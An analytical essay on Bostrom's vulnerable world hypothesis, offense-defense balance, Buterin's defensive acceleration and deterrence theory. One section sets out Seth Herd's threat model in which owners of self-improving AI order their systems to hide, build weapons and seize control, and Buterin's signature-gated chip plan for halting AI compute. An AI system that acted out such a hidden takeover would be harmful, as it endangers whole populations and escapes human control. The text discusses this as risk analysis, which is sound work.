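The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of humanity, more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom set the bar below extinction because he thought even people who distrust surveillance or value their country's sovereignty might give up some sovereignty to avoid losses on this scale.

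The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- **Weak preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Weak global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

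Only the second feature is political fragmentation. A world government that could not monitor its citizens would leave the first and third in place, and easy nukes would destroy it too. Bostrom says his condition differs from what international relations scholars call anarchy because it includes a lack of control "at the bottom" as well as at the top. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and these failures would matter far more if a murderer could destroy a city.

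Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A vulnerable world does not have to end in disaster. The danger from easy nukes would pass if someone found an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if states became able to stop people from setting off the bombs.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

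Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a type 1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization with it. The easier the technology is to use, the less damage each use has to do for this to happen. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they could make only one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If they could make a germ that can kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Easy nukes lie between these cases, since hundreds of people acting independently might each destroy a city, though none could destroy hundreds alone.

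In a type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause the destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Suppose that during the Cold War missile submarines had been easy to track, each nuclear explosion had destroyed other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody had been able to detect a launch in time to respond. Neither superpower could then have counted on being able to retaliate, and each would have feared that the other was about to attack.

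The imagined technologies make it easy to attack the missiles a country would use to retaliate, so striking first becomes an enormous advantage, even though the cost ratio for destroying a city hardly changes. Scholars disagree about how close the real world came to this kind of disaster. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while Waltz thought the risk had always been very low.

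Greater gains from attacking can also create this kind of vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a case in which a large nuclear assault could bring great economic gains, for example because new manufacturing methods had made land and raw materials far more valuable. War could then become more likely even if weapons and defenses stayed the same.

In a type 2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm because it benefits them, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. He also imagines an action that saves each person a small fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. A wall or a missile shield would not help, because the damage is a by-product of ordinary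 life and not the result of an attack.

The last kind, type 0, is an accident. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test confirmed them. In 1954 the designers of an American thermonuclear bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. The extra yield alone equaled about 600 Hiroshima bombs, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the scientists made their mistake about the lithium and not about the atmosphere.

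The warming example contradicts the strong form of the claim about political fragmentation, since independent states could devastate civilization by failing to agree on emissions even if none of them could conquer another. Accidents are another danger that defense dominance would not remove. But a pure accident does not support the case for unity, because Bostrom reserves type 0 for cases in which well-coordinated people would have made the same mistake.

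Real cases can combine an accident with rivalry. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not. Bostrom classifies this as type 2a because competition pushes the actors to take the risk. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could force the leading developer to make a similar choice between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

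### The arithmetic of many actors

An invented example shows how the number of actors, their motives and the ease of attack combine. The figures are not Bostrom's and do not estimate any real danger. Suppose 1,000 groups are capable of an attack that would devastate civilization. Each year, each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying, and each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success. This means an average of one attempt a year and a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 percent (0.99^100).

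For small risks, the chance of survival is roughly *e*^(−*NpqT*), where *N* is the number of capable groups, *p* is the yearly chance that each group tries, *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *T* is the number of years. Cutting any one of *N*, *p* or *q* tenfold raises the chance of survival over the century to about 90 percent.

The offense-defense balance mainly affects *q*, the chance that an attack succeeds. In this example, a tenfold improvement in defenses has the same effect on safety as a tenfold cut in the number of capable groups or in their willingness to attack. Other changes can also outweigh better defenses. If defenses cut the chance of success tenfold while cheaper equipment raises the number of capable groups a hundredfold, the chance of surviving the century falls to about 1 in 22,000.

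Political fragmentation matters because each government polices only its own territory. Suppose every state but one stops all the groups within its borders, and the remaining state is home to a tenth of them. The chance of surviving the century is then 90 percent instead of 100. If the other groups can move there before anyone stops them, the policing achieves almost nothing. The freedom to leave that saved the Huguenots would also help people planning a massacre. Bostrom notes that someone with bad intentions can already look for a country with lax laboratory rules, and he thinks a sufficiently deadly biotechnology would make it unacceptable for even one state to lack adequate controls.

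The example assumes that attempts are independent and that the three numbers stay the same for a hundred years. Both assumptions can fail. A spectacular attempt might inspire others, as Bostrom expects would happen after a first easy nuke, and that would lower the chance of survival. Uncertainty that all the groups share raises it. If the 1 in 100 means there is a 1 percent chance that the weapon works at all, then either every attempt succeeds or none does, and the chance of surviving the century is about 99 percent. Much of the real uncertainty about black balls is of this shared kind, since nobody knows whether any exist.

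In the example, halving the willingness to attack would raise survival from 37 to 61 percent, but Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. This is because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. If it lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill is roughly equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of would-be attackers therefore matters only in the narrow range of cases where the full number would be enough to devastate civilization and half would not.

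An earlier model, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), considers only how many entities possess a civilization-ending technology and how likely each is to trigger it. The model assumes that the technology never fails once triggered, so it represents defenses as a reduction in the number of entities that effectively possess it. If even one remaining entity is certain to use the technology, perhaps because it acquired it for that purpose, the civilization is certain to end, regardless of how willing the others are on average.

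Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world. Stopping all technological development would be nearly impossible and itself a catastrophe, though he favors slowing the most dangerous work and speeding up protective work. Changing people's motives might help when the danger comes from a few states, but it is hopeless when one killer among billions is enough to cause catastrophe. The other two are preventive policing, which would require intensive surveillance, and global governance strong enough to compel states. He thinks these two together could handle most vulnerabilities but acknowledges that both could have very bad consequences.

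Bostrom says the governance would not have to be democratic or even legitimate to prevent devastation. One superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. He also doubts that states could safely wait until a black ball appears, because decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, and a dangerous recipe might spread across the internet within days. He grants in a note that states sometimes succeed in cooperating, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

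### Hanson's and Nielsen's objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He singled out the passage in which Bostrom explains that he will say almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance, partly because they are "already rather well known and widely appreciated". Hanson replied that a writer who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance should also look for unfamiliar harms. In the published paper, Bostrom asks readers not to take his silence as a sign that the arguments against stronger governance are weak, and he names several of them. This answers the charge of unfairness, but Bostrom does not attempt the search for new harms that Hanson wanted.

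Hanson also doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had seen no data series showing that guns, germs, poisons and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as many people in technology were warning. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. The researcher Anders Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The index of weapon lethality he looked at rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

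The flat trend is good evidence that small groups had not been growing steadily more dangerous up to 2018. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns what people will eventually be able to do. Even if glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb, a chart drawn in 1932, before anyone had discovered this, would have looked reassuring. The same reply could be made to any flat trend, however long, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

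Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense. Someone could refute its opposite by inventing a cheap technology that kills everyone, but even this would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He still thinks evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. He is cautious because fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons would all have been hard to predict. He contrasts Bostrom's definition with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make their extinction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He regards the two as ends of a continuum and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume that the world is at the friendly end without arguing for it.

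Some people argue that a catastrophe that was very easy to cause would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, while someone who understands physics or chemistry can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that would spread through the sand and consume everything in its path. He has not done the detailed calculations to confirm this would work.

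Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics and the level of technology determined whether such recipes exist. He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history and on what else is in the environment, as the magnesium planet illustrates. A germ that starts a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose immune systems can handle it, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire service. So people may be able to make a technology less dangerous after inventing it, which would amount to changing the color of a ball after drawing it from the urn.

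*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a similar complaint about the simplest version of the urn, in which each draw is random and independent of the others. In that version, no technology can reduce the danger from another. If every major invention carried the same 0.1 percent chance of being a black ball, the chance of surviving a thousand of them would be about 37 percent, and it would fall toward zero with further inventions. If the first carried a 1 percent chance and each later one half the chance of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 2 percent. Bostrom concedes that the simple urn is unrealistic, and suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their color, or elastic bands that drag others out. Much of the intuition that a black ball must come eventually depends on the urn, though his definition does not.

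Hanson's broadest worry was that "bad cases make bad law". People who reason from extreme and unlikely disasters may accept too much government, and it is hard to weigh those disasters against equally extreme ones that governments might cause. Bostrom partly answers this by saying that the strength of his argument for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* likewise defended Bostrom, noting that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of black ball turns up. But nobody knows how likely that is. Nielsen is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedies and suspects there are other ways out, though he also asks whether someone could design surveillance that detects catastrophic plots and reliably protects liberty.

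### Several owners of self-improving AI

Bostrom mentions the race to build superintelligent machines only in a note. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the AI researcher Seth Herd (2024) considered what might happen after such a race if engineers had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its makers intend. He expected the first systems that could match people at most mental work to obey whoever controlled them, because the people in charge of such projects like power and because obedience is probably easier to build than good values.

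Herd then supposed that AI would improve fairly gradually. The first owner would find it difficult to stop everyone else from building similar systems. Sabotaging rival projects and watching for new ones could fail or lead to nuclear war, and many owners would not dare to try. The number of owners would therefore grow, and their systems would become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its new capabilities to improve itself further. Sooner or later, he feared, someone would tell their system to hide, build factories underground or in space, develop new weapons and take over. He thought the first to do so would probably win.

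Herd called this a non-iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with a growing number of players. Each player gains by betraying the others, whatever they do, and because the game is played only once, nobody can punish a betrayal later. This describes an owner who would rather rule the world than share it. An owner who would rather live in peace is closer to the governments in the security dilemma, and might attack only from fear that someone else was about to. Reassurance could work on this owner, but not on one who wants to rule. Herd's main worry became that the most ruthless owner would move first, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

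The number of owners then matters for the same reason as the number of capable groups. If each owner had a 1 percent chance of attacking in any year, three owners would have about a 74 percent chance of getting through a decade without an attack. Ten owners would have a 37 percent chance, and a hundred would have almost no chance. These invented figures fit Herd's conclusion that a handful of governments might survive with such systems for a while, though not indefinitely.

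One commenter on Herd's post saw a contradiction between his claims that the first to attack wins and that the first owner would struggle to stop everyone else. The commenter argued that if a surprise attack can defeat all rivals, the first owner can use one to prevent further AI projects. Herd replied that such an attack could succeed and still be bloody, so a cautious owner might put it off until someone worse acted. He later revised his forecast and expected the first owners to try to stop the spread of such systems even at considerable risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits of their AI to win over other governments.

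Herd had also remarked that humanity has survived the nuclear standoff with "only nine participants". A commenter replied that more nuclear powers might mean more deterrence, because an aggressor would have to fear all the others. This is plausible when the others can see who attacked and can still retaliate. But Herd's attacker hides first and strikes only once it expects to win, so extra rivals would deter it only if they could find its factories or protect some of their own forces. Another commenter pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice. If a fight for supremacy was likely to end in disaster and a cooperative arrangement was available, the systems would presumably tell their owners so. That would help with owners who are frightened or mistaken, but an owner willing to gamble everyone else's lives for power might attack anyway.

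The most basic objection was that attack is not so much easier than defense. One commenter thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's description and doubted that other fields resembled it. Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who states more carefully what Herd's argument requires. The conflict has to settle on some technology that favors either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly. If the technology favors the more intelligent side, a large enough lead in intelligence could be decisive even in a kind of conflict where defense has the advantage between equals.

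Tyre thought these conditions were likely to hold because of what he called adverse selection. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so defense could have the advantage against most kinds of attack and still lose. But a method is only useful to the attacker if it gives a large enough advantage and rivals don't discover the preparations. Better defenses and detection would leave fewer useful methods, and Herd's argument fails if they can eliminate them all before many people own such systems.

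## The view that better defenses can keep a divided world safe

What people invent, and in what order, partly determines how many methods of attack stay useful. A germ that would kill millions in a modern city might do little harm in one that already had clean indoor air and could make a new vaccine within weeks. Supporters of this view therefore treat the offense-defense balance as something people can choose. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first.

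The risk grows with the time between the arrival of the danger and the arrival of the defense. Suppose a cheap way of making such germs arrives in 2040, a good defense arrives in 2050, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in each year between. The total risk is then about 10 percent. If researchers develop the defense eight years sooner, the risk falls to 2 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by eight years would help just as much, but it is harder in a divided world because every state with capable laboratories has to go along with it. One rich government or foundation can pay for research on air filters by itself.

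### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who cofounded the Ethereum blockchain, turned this idea into a plan of action in a 2023 essay and revised it in *d/acc* (2025). He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and says the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. At the time, people who wanted to speed up all technology were arguing with people who feared that advanced AI would kill or disempower everyone. Buterin agrees with the first group about most inventions, since the gains in life expectancy over the last century far outweigh the losses of the two world wars. But he thinks people repaired the damage from earlier technologies by deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and solar power became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers and governments to work on it.

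Buterin sorts defenses into four kinds. Large-scale physical defense includes missile interceptors, but he puts more weight on infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. Biological defense includes air filtering, testing and quick vaccines. The other two, cyber defense and info defense, differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense protects against attackers everyone can recognize, such as a thief who empties a stranger's digital wallet. Info defense deals with cases where people agree much less, such as misleading posts. His favorite example of it is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows readers a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

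In *d/acc* he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filters in most buildings already slow the virus, and people can update their pocket air testers to detect it within a day of scientists sequencing it. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak ends in two months without anyone having to order a lockdown.

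A world government could also install air filters, so safety alone doesn't explain why Buterin wants decentralized defenses. Bostrom once imagined another defense, a "freedom tag" with a camera and microphone that everyone has to wear so that machines can watch for plots. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He writes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

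He also thinks that free and plural societies last longer when defense is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Someone may also offer to protect everyone else and then never give up power. His examples of freedom under easy defense are mountainous Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people long stayed out of reach of lowland states. His example of easy attack is the open Eurasian steppe.

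Ancient China fits this argument, since the number of independent states fell from two hundred to one as conquest became easier. But Buterin picked his examples to illustrate the point, and freedom may also make defense easier. Van Evera thought that popular governments make conquest harder because they can arm their citizens. Medieval castles, which Buterin mentions, are an awkward case because they made attack very difficult but mostly protected lords. Whether easy defense supports freedom therefore depends on whether ordinary people can afford the defense, which the cost ratio doesn't measure.

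The program also requires people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. Buterin concedes that some technologies will be both, and that a technology's role can change over time. He compares the distinction to the idea of freedom, which people find useful even though they disagree about exactly what it covers.

### Who pays for defenses

Buterin grants that avoiding central control makes many ordinary business models harder to use. A company that publishes its vaccine recipe, for example, can't easily charge for it. He also grants that the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about are still proprietary. He therefore spends much of *d/acc* on ways to fund public goods, projects that benefit many people but have no obvious way to earn money.

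One such funder is Balvi, which began with a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. It pays for work on vaccines, cheap tests, masks and the early detection of airborne diseases, and requires the projects it funds to be open source. AI companies have also taken up the idea. OpenAI says that its Rosalind Biodefense program is meant to "advance defensive acceleration in biology". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written that attack has an advantage over defense in biology but that future technology could conceivably reverse this.

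The United States has committed itself to a more aggressive kind of defense in computer networks. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) describes the country as eight years into a strategy under which its Cyber Command continually operates against foreign adversaries and disrupts their activities. The strategy rests partly on a theory that this will eventually make cyberspace more stable. It is supposed to work by burdening the attacker, whereas a filter or a vaccine protects the target.

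### When attacking stops paying

An argument made in 2026 holds that independent powers can keep the peace without anyone ruling over them, because even an easy attack is not worthwhile when detection is likely, punishment is severe and the gains are small. This situation is called the attacker's dilemma, a reversal of the older "defender's dilemma". The Irish Republican Army described the defender's dilemma in 1984, after trying to kill Margaret Thatcher and her cabinet with a bomb, when it said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always.

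The security specialists Richard Bejtlich and David Bianco pointed out that an intruder in a computer network has to stay hidden at every step, while the defender needs to notice only one. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has a 10 percent chance of giving the intruder away, the defender has a 65 percent chance of noticing. Bejtlich added that a bigger incident is more likely to attract attention. A plot that needs many people is also easier to expose, because any of them can leak it.

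*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) studies how parties who distrust each other can compute something together, such as the result of an auction, without revealing their private figures. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the rules, though they may snoop, or that some parties will do anything. The first assumption is often too trusting, and protecting against the second takes a lot of computation. The paper precisely defines a "covert adversary" in between, who is willing to cheat but weighs the benefits against the risk of getting caught.

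A deterrence factor, *ε*, between 0 and 1 measures the protection. If a strategy has probability *p* of cheating successfully, the honest parties must catch the cheater with probability at least *ε* × *p*. For example, if *ε* is one half and a strategy would succeed 20 percent of the time, they must catch the cheater at least 10 percent of the time.

One of their methods works like a random inspection. One party prepares several sealed copies of the calculation. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, and uses the remaining copy if the others were prepared correctly. With three copies, a single rigged copy has a one in three chance of escaping inspection. When this is combined with a check on how the parties enter their figures, the deterrence factor, or minimum chance of catching a cheater, is one half with three copies and about nine tenths with ten. Cheating can still succeed, but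 this protection takes far less computation than making cheating impossible.

Suppose a government can steal weapon designs that are worth $10 million to it and that it would keep even if the theft were exposed. Exposure would cost it $30 million in lost trade. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, the expected penalty is $6 million, so the theft is worthwhile. Raising the chance to 50 percent increases the expected penalty to $15 million, which is more than the designs are worth. The government should expect a net loss if the chance of exposure is above one third.

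The threshold falls to one quarter if the government also loses the designs when it is caught. Similarly, in Aumann and Lindell's stronger definition, a detected cheater learns nothing. They compare the weaker definition to letting bank robbers keep the money. Ordinary defenses also make deterrence easier, so a defense that would stop only part of an attack can still prevent all of it. If better encryption leaves only $2 million worth of designs to steal, a 7 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter the theft, even when the thief keeps what it took.

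Within a country, courts impose the $30 million penalty. Between independent states, the victim and its friends have to impose it at their own expense, and each may prefer to leave it to the others, as the great powers did with Hitler in the 1930s. The attacker's dilemma therefore depends on some cooperation among states, though much less than a common government would require.

Healey and Snyder conclude that disrupting adversaries in cyberspace may harm them but is unlikely to bring long-term stability. This counts against the hope that harming attackers will by itself calm a conflict. It is weaker evidence against the attacker's dilemma, which requires a penalty that an attacker can avoid by not attacking. A rival that expects constant disruption whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Better detection may also help more than retaliation has. *Deception and Detection*, an article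 in *International Security*, argues that automation by AI will favor cyber defense because attackers depend on creative deception.

A state that detects an attack may not know who carried it out. Suppose a state has hostile neighbors to its north and south, and an alarm that goes off only for attacks from the north. If it improves the alarm so that attacks from the south set it off too, it misses fewer attacks but no longer knows whom to punish when the alarm sounds. If it hesitates to retaliate, the northern neighbor has less to fear than before. Game theorists have shown that improving detection in this way can raise the total probability of an attack. The problem could be especially serious in biology because, as Buterin notes, someone could release an engineered virus without anyone being able to tell who made it.

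### Defenses that move the danger

The essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* objects that a defense against one attack can make another more attractive. In its example, Countryland fears an invasion by its neighbor Nationplace. It spends billions on impenetrable walls along its borders with Nationplace and a third country, Stateground. The walls make invading Countryland much more expensive.

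But Stateground has secretly stored highly contagious germs. It had never used them because an epidemic in Countryland would have spread back across the border, and Stateground is too poor to protect its own people. The walls would now keep infected people in Countryland. By protecting itself against one neighbor's tanks, Countryland has made it safer for the other neighbor to use biological weapons. The essay sums up such effects in a compound ratio, but the objection doesn't depend on that ratio.

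A defense can also free its owner to attack by removing fear of the consequences. A shield against nuclear missiles might do this. Similarly, a government that had quietly vaccinated its population could release a germ that it would otherwise have been afraid to use.

Defenders of Buterin's program can reply that these defenses protect only one side. If Countryland had cleaned its indoor air and published a recipe for a vaccine, Stateground's germs would have lost most of their value as weapons. Shared protection also makes an attacker less afraid that the disease will spread back to its own people, but it protects the victim at least as well, so the attacker has less to gain. Buterin wants defenses to be open and decentralized mainly to protect freedom and public trust, but this requirement also excludes the secret vaccine and many other defenses that would be dangerous in one country's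 hands.

This reply is good for vaccines and clean air but less convincing for defenses that states can't safely share. A government that told its rivals exactly how it tracks their missiles might soon be unable to track them. Poverty can also make sharing fail, since a free recipe is of little use to a country without laboratories. If Stateground's people remain unprotected, its government still has to fear its own germs, but its people are also exposed to everyone else's.

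The essay finds some defensive technology very promising, especially in biology, and accepts that in some conflicts, such as those with lone terrorists, it makes sense to treat the "good guys" as always the defenders. Between great powers, however, either side may become the attacker, and a defense that reassures one can alarm the other. The objection to relying on better defenses is therefore strongest for the conflicts that political fragmentation creates, and weakest for attacks by the small groups that Bostrom worried about.

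### Attackers who do not fear punishment

Lost trade will not deter a sect that wants the world to end, even if exposure is certain. A ruler who expects to survive retaliation in a bunker may also give it little weight. The attacker's dilemma does not deter such people, and better detection will help against them only if the defender detects the attack early enough to stop it.

Physical defenses don't have this weakness, since an air filter works as well against a fanatic as against a calculating government. Someone who holds the defensive view can therefore rely on the threat of punishment to restrain most states and on physical defenses to stop everyone else. This is reasonable, but it means that physical defenses must stop the most determined attackers, and they have to work every time if a single successful attack would devastate civilization.

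Herd objected more broadly to the 2026 argument. He thought it clarified how several owners of roughly human-level AI might coexist, but doubted that their coexistence would last once someone had a superintelligent system. The owner of such a system could prepare an attack in hiding, as in Herd's earlier scenario, without human accomplices who might leak the plan. An owner who cared about few other people could also accept retaliation against everyone left behind. An attacker would therefore be less likely to be caught or punished, and would have more to gain. Herd conceded that the earlier, human-level systems might help their owners agree to stop anyone from building a superintelligent one.

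A related problem with Buterin's program is that it takes time. One reader of his 2023 essay pointed out that smog and the hole in the ozone layer had existed for years before people dealt with them. A superintelligent AI might leave no time to learn from a first mistake. In *d/acc*, Buterin says the criticism he found most compelling was that AI might match people within about three years and become superintelligent within another three. The world could not harden its hospitals and computers that quickly, so it would also have to slow down the dangerous technology.

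He would start with legal liability, both for the users and makers of AI and for people whose equipment an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. Every power company and laboratory would then have a reason to secure its machines. But he admits that liability does not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely to be responsible for an AI catastrophe.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep an ally's computers running while shutting down a rival's. Buterin prefers this to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's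 proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force limits on China.

Buterin calls both measures temporary, because whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. They would allow more time to build the defenses. But since all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could halt most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. The three bodies would together be a common authority over one narrow matter, and a state that makes its own chips could refuse to accept it. So when time is short, his plan still depends on rivals reaching the kind of agreement that better defenses were supposed to make less necessary.

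## The view that the balance is the wrong thing to look at

Jervis, Bostrom and Buterin draw very different lessons from the ease of attack, but all three think it matters a great deal. Other writers are less sure. Some think scholars have never defined the offense-defense balance well enough to measure it. Others think no single number can describe the balance in a world of many countries, that it hardly changes over the centuries, or that easier attack sometimes leaves states better off.

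### Conflicting definitions

Jack Levy, whose data on great-power wars Fearon used, complained in 1984 that scholars had defined the balance in conflicting ways and that the concept was too vague to be of much use. Trager, Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe list several of the definitions. Some writers mean how easy it is to take territory, others whether the available weapons suit attackers or defenders, and others how many resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender. These definitions can lead to different conclusions. Tanks suit an advancing army, for example, but defenders can also counterattack with them, so a better tank that both sides buy may not change how many resources an attacker needs.

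Scholars also disagree about what the balance should include. Keir Lieber argued in 2000 that the concept is more useful if it covers only technology, but that technology has had much less influence on war than the theory supposes. The theory may therefore explain little if the balance covers only technology, while including alliances and everything else that helps a defender risks the circularity that Fearon complained of.

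Stephen Biddle argued in 2001 that how armies use their forces matters more than what forces they have. The fall of France in 1940 illustrates his point. Both armies had the same kinds of weapons, including tanks, but the Germans put nearly all of their tanks into ten divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while the French spread more of theirs among slower units. A German attack on France was therefore easier than a French attack on Germany would have been. Biddle thought the best defense usually has depth, meaning the defender gives up some ground and keeps troops in reserve for a counterattack. The Soviet army defended this way at Kursk in 1943 and stopped the kind of tank offensive that had encircled whole Soviet armies two years earlier.

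In 1998, before Lieber and Biddle wrote, Glaser and Kaufmann argued that critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Their cost ratio applies to a particular attacker and defender, and an analyst can estimate it much as a military planner would, by asking what force the attacker would need to take a given territory. They acknowledged that their approach might draw new criticism.

*Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, by Cogan and Panda, is a recent example of such an analysis, and it is more useful than calling drones "offensive" or "defensive". It examines whether drones help Taiwan defend itself against China, using four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, the attacker's territorial goals, how close each side comes to the best available strategy, and how each side uses its forces. It concludes that drones can help Taiwan by wearing down an invading force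 and making it harder to supply, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine.

Vagueness is therefore a good objection to sweeping claims, such as the claim that biotechnology favors offense, but a much weaker objection to an estimate for one attack on one defender. Such an estimate still depends on how well both sides fight. For example, a ratio calculated for competent generals would have made France look safer in 1940 than it was.

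### One strong border and one weak one

The essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, from the blog The Course Correct, accepts that each possible attack has a cost ratio but denies that these ratios can be combined into a single balance. In its example, Countryland is an open plain and its neighbor Nationplace is mountainous. To seize half of Nationplace, Countryland would have to spend three times what Nationplace spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. To seize all of it, Countryland might only need to match Nationplace's spending, because Nationplace's small population can't guard the whole country. If Nationplace improves its defenses only against the smaller attack, it may encourage the larger one.

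Attacking in the other direction is much easier. Countryland has few natural barriers and Nationplace has built its army for attack, so Countryland needs six dollars of defense to stop each dollar of attack. That ratio is 1:6. Multiplying the ratios for the two directions gives what the essay, following Glaser and Kaufmann, calls the compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The compound ratio is below one, so the pair leans toward offense even though Nationplace has a strong defense.

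For example, suppose Nationplace has $1 million of forces for defense and $1 million for attack. Countryland would have to spend $6 million to be safe from Nationplace but only $3 million to seize half of it, so attack is the cheaper way to deal with the threat. Nationplace also gets more from spending on attack, because each dollar offsets six of Countryland's, compared with three for a dollar spent on defense. Both governments therefore have a reason to prefer attack, although which would strike first depends on many other factors.

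Countryland could change this by fortifying its border. If the ratio for an attack on Countryland rose from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound ratio would be 3:1, and both countries would get more from defense.

However, a compound ratio above one does not make both countries safe. If Countryland raised its ratio only from 1:6 to 1:2, the product would be 3:2, which favors defense. But Nationplace could still overcome $2 million of defense with $1 million of attack, and an ambitious government there might do so. The compound ratio is more useful for judging whether two frightened states would rather spend on attack or defense than for judging whether one of them could be a victim of the other.

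The balance can differ greatly between pairs of countries in the same period. Napoleon had a large advantage when he attacked Austria or Prussia and a much smaller one, if any, when he attacked Russia. As Trager and his coauthors recount, he invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. The next year he invaded Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. His armies moved quickly because they could live off the rich farmland of central Europe. Russia was poorer and much larger, so in 1812 he needed a vast supply train, and the Russians could retreat for hundreds of miles without losing the war. He assembled 685,000 men for the invasion and lost most of them.

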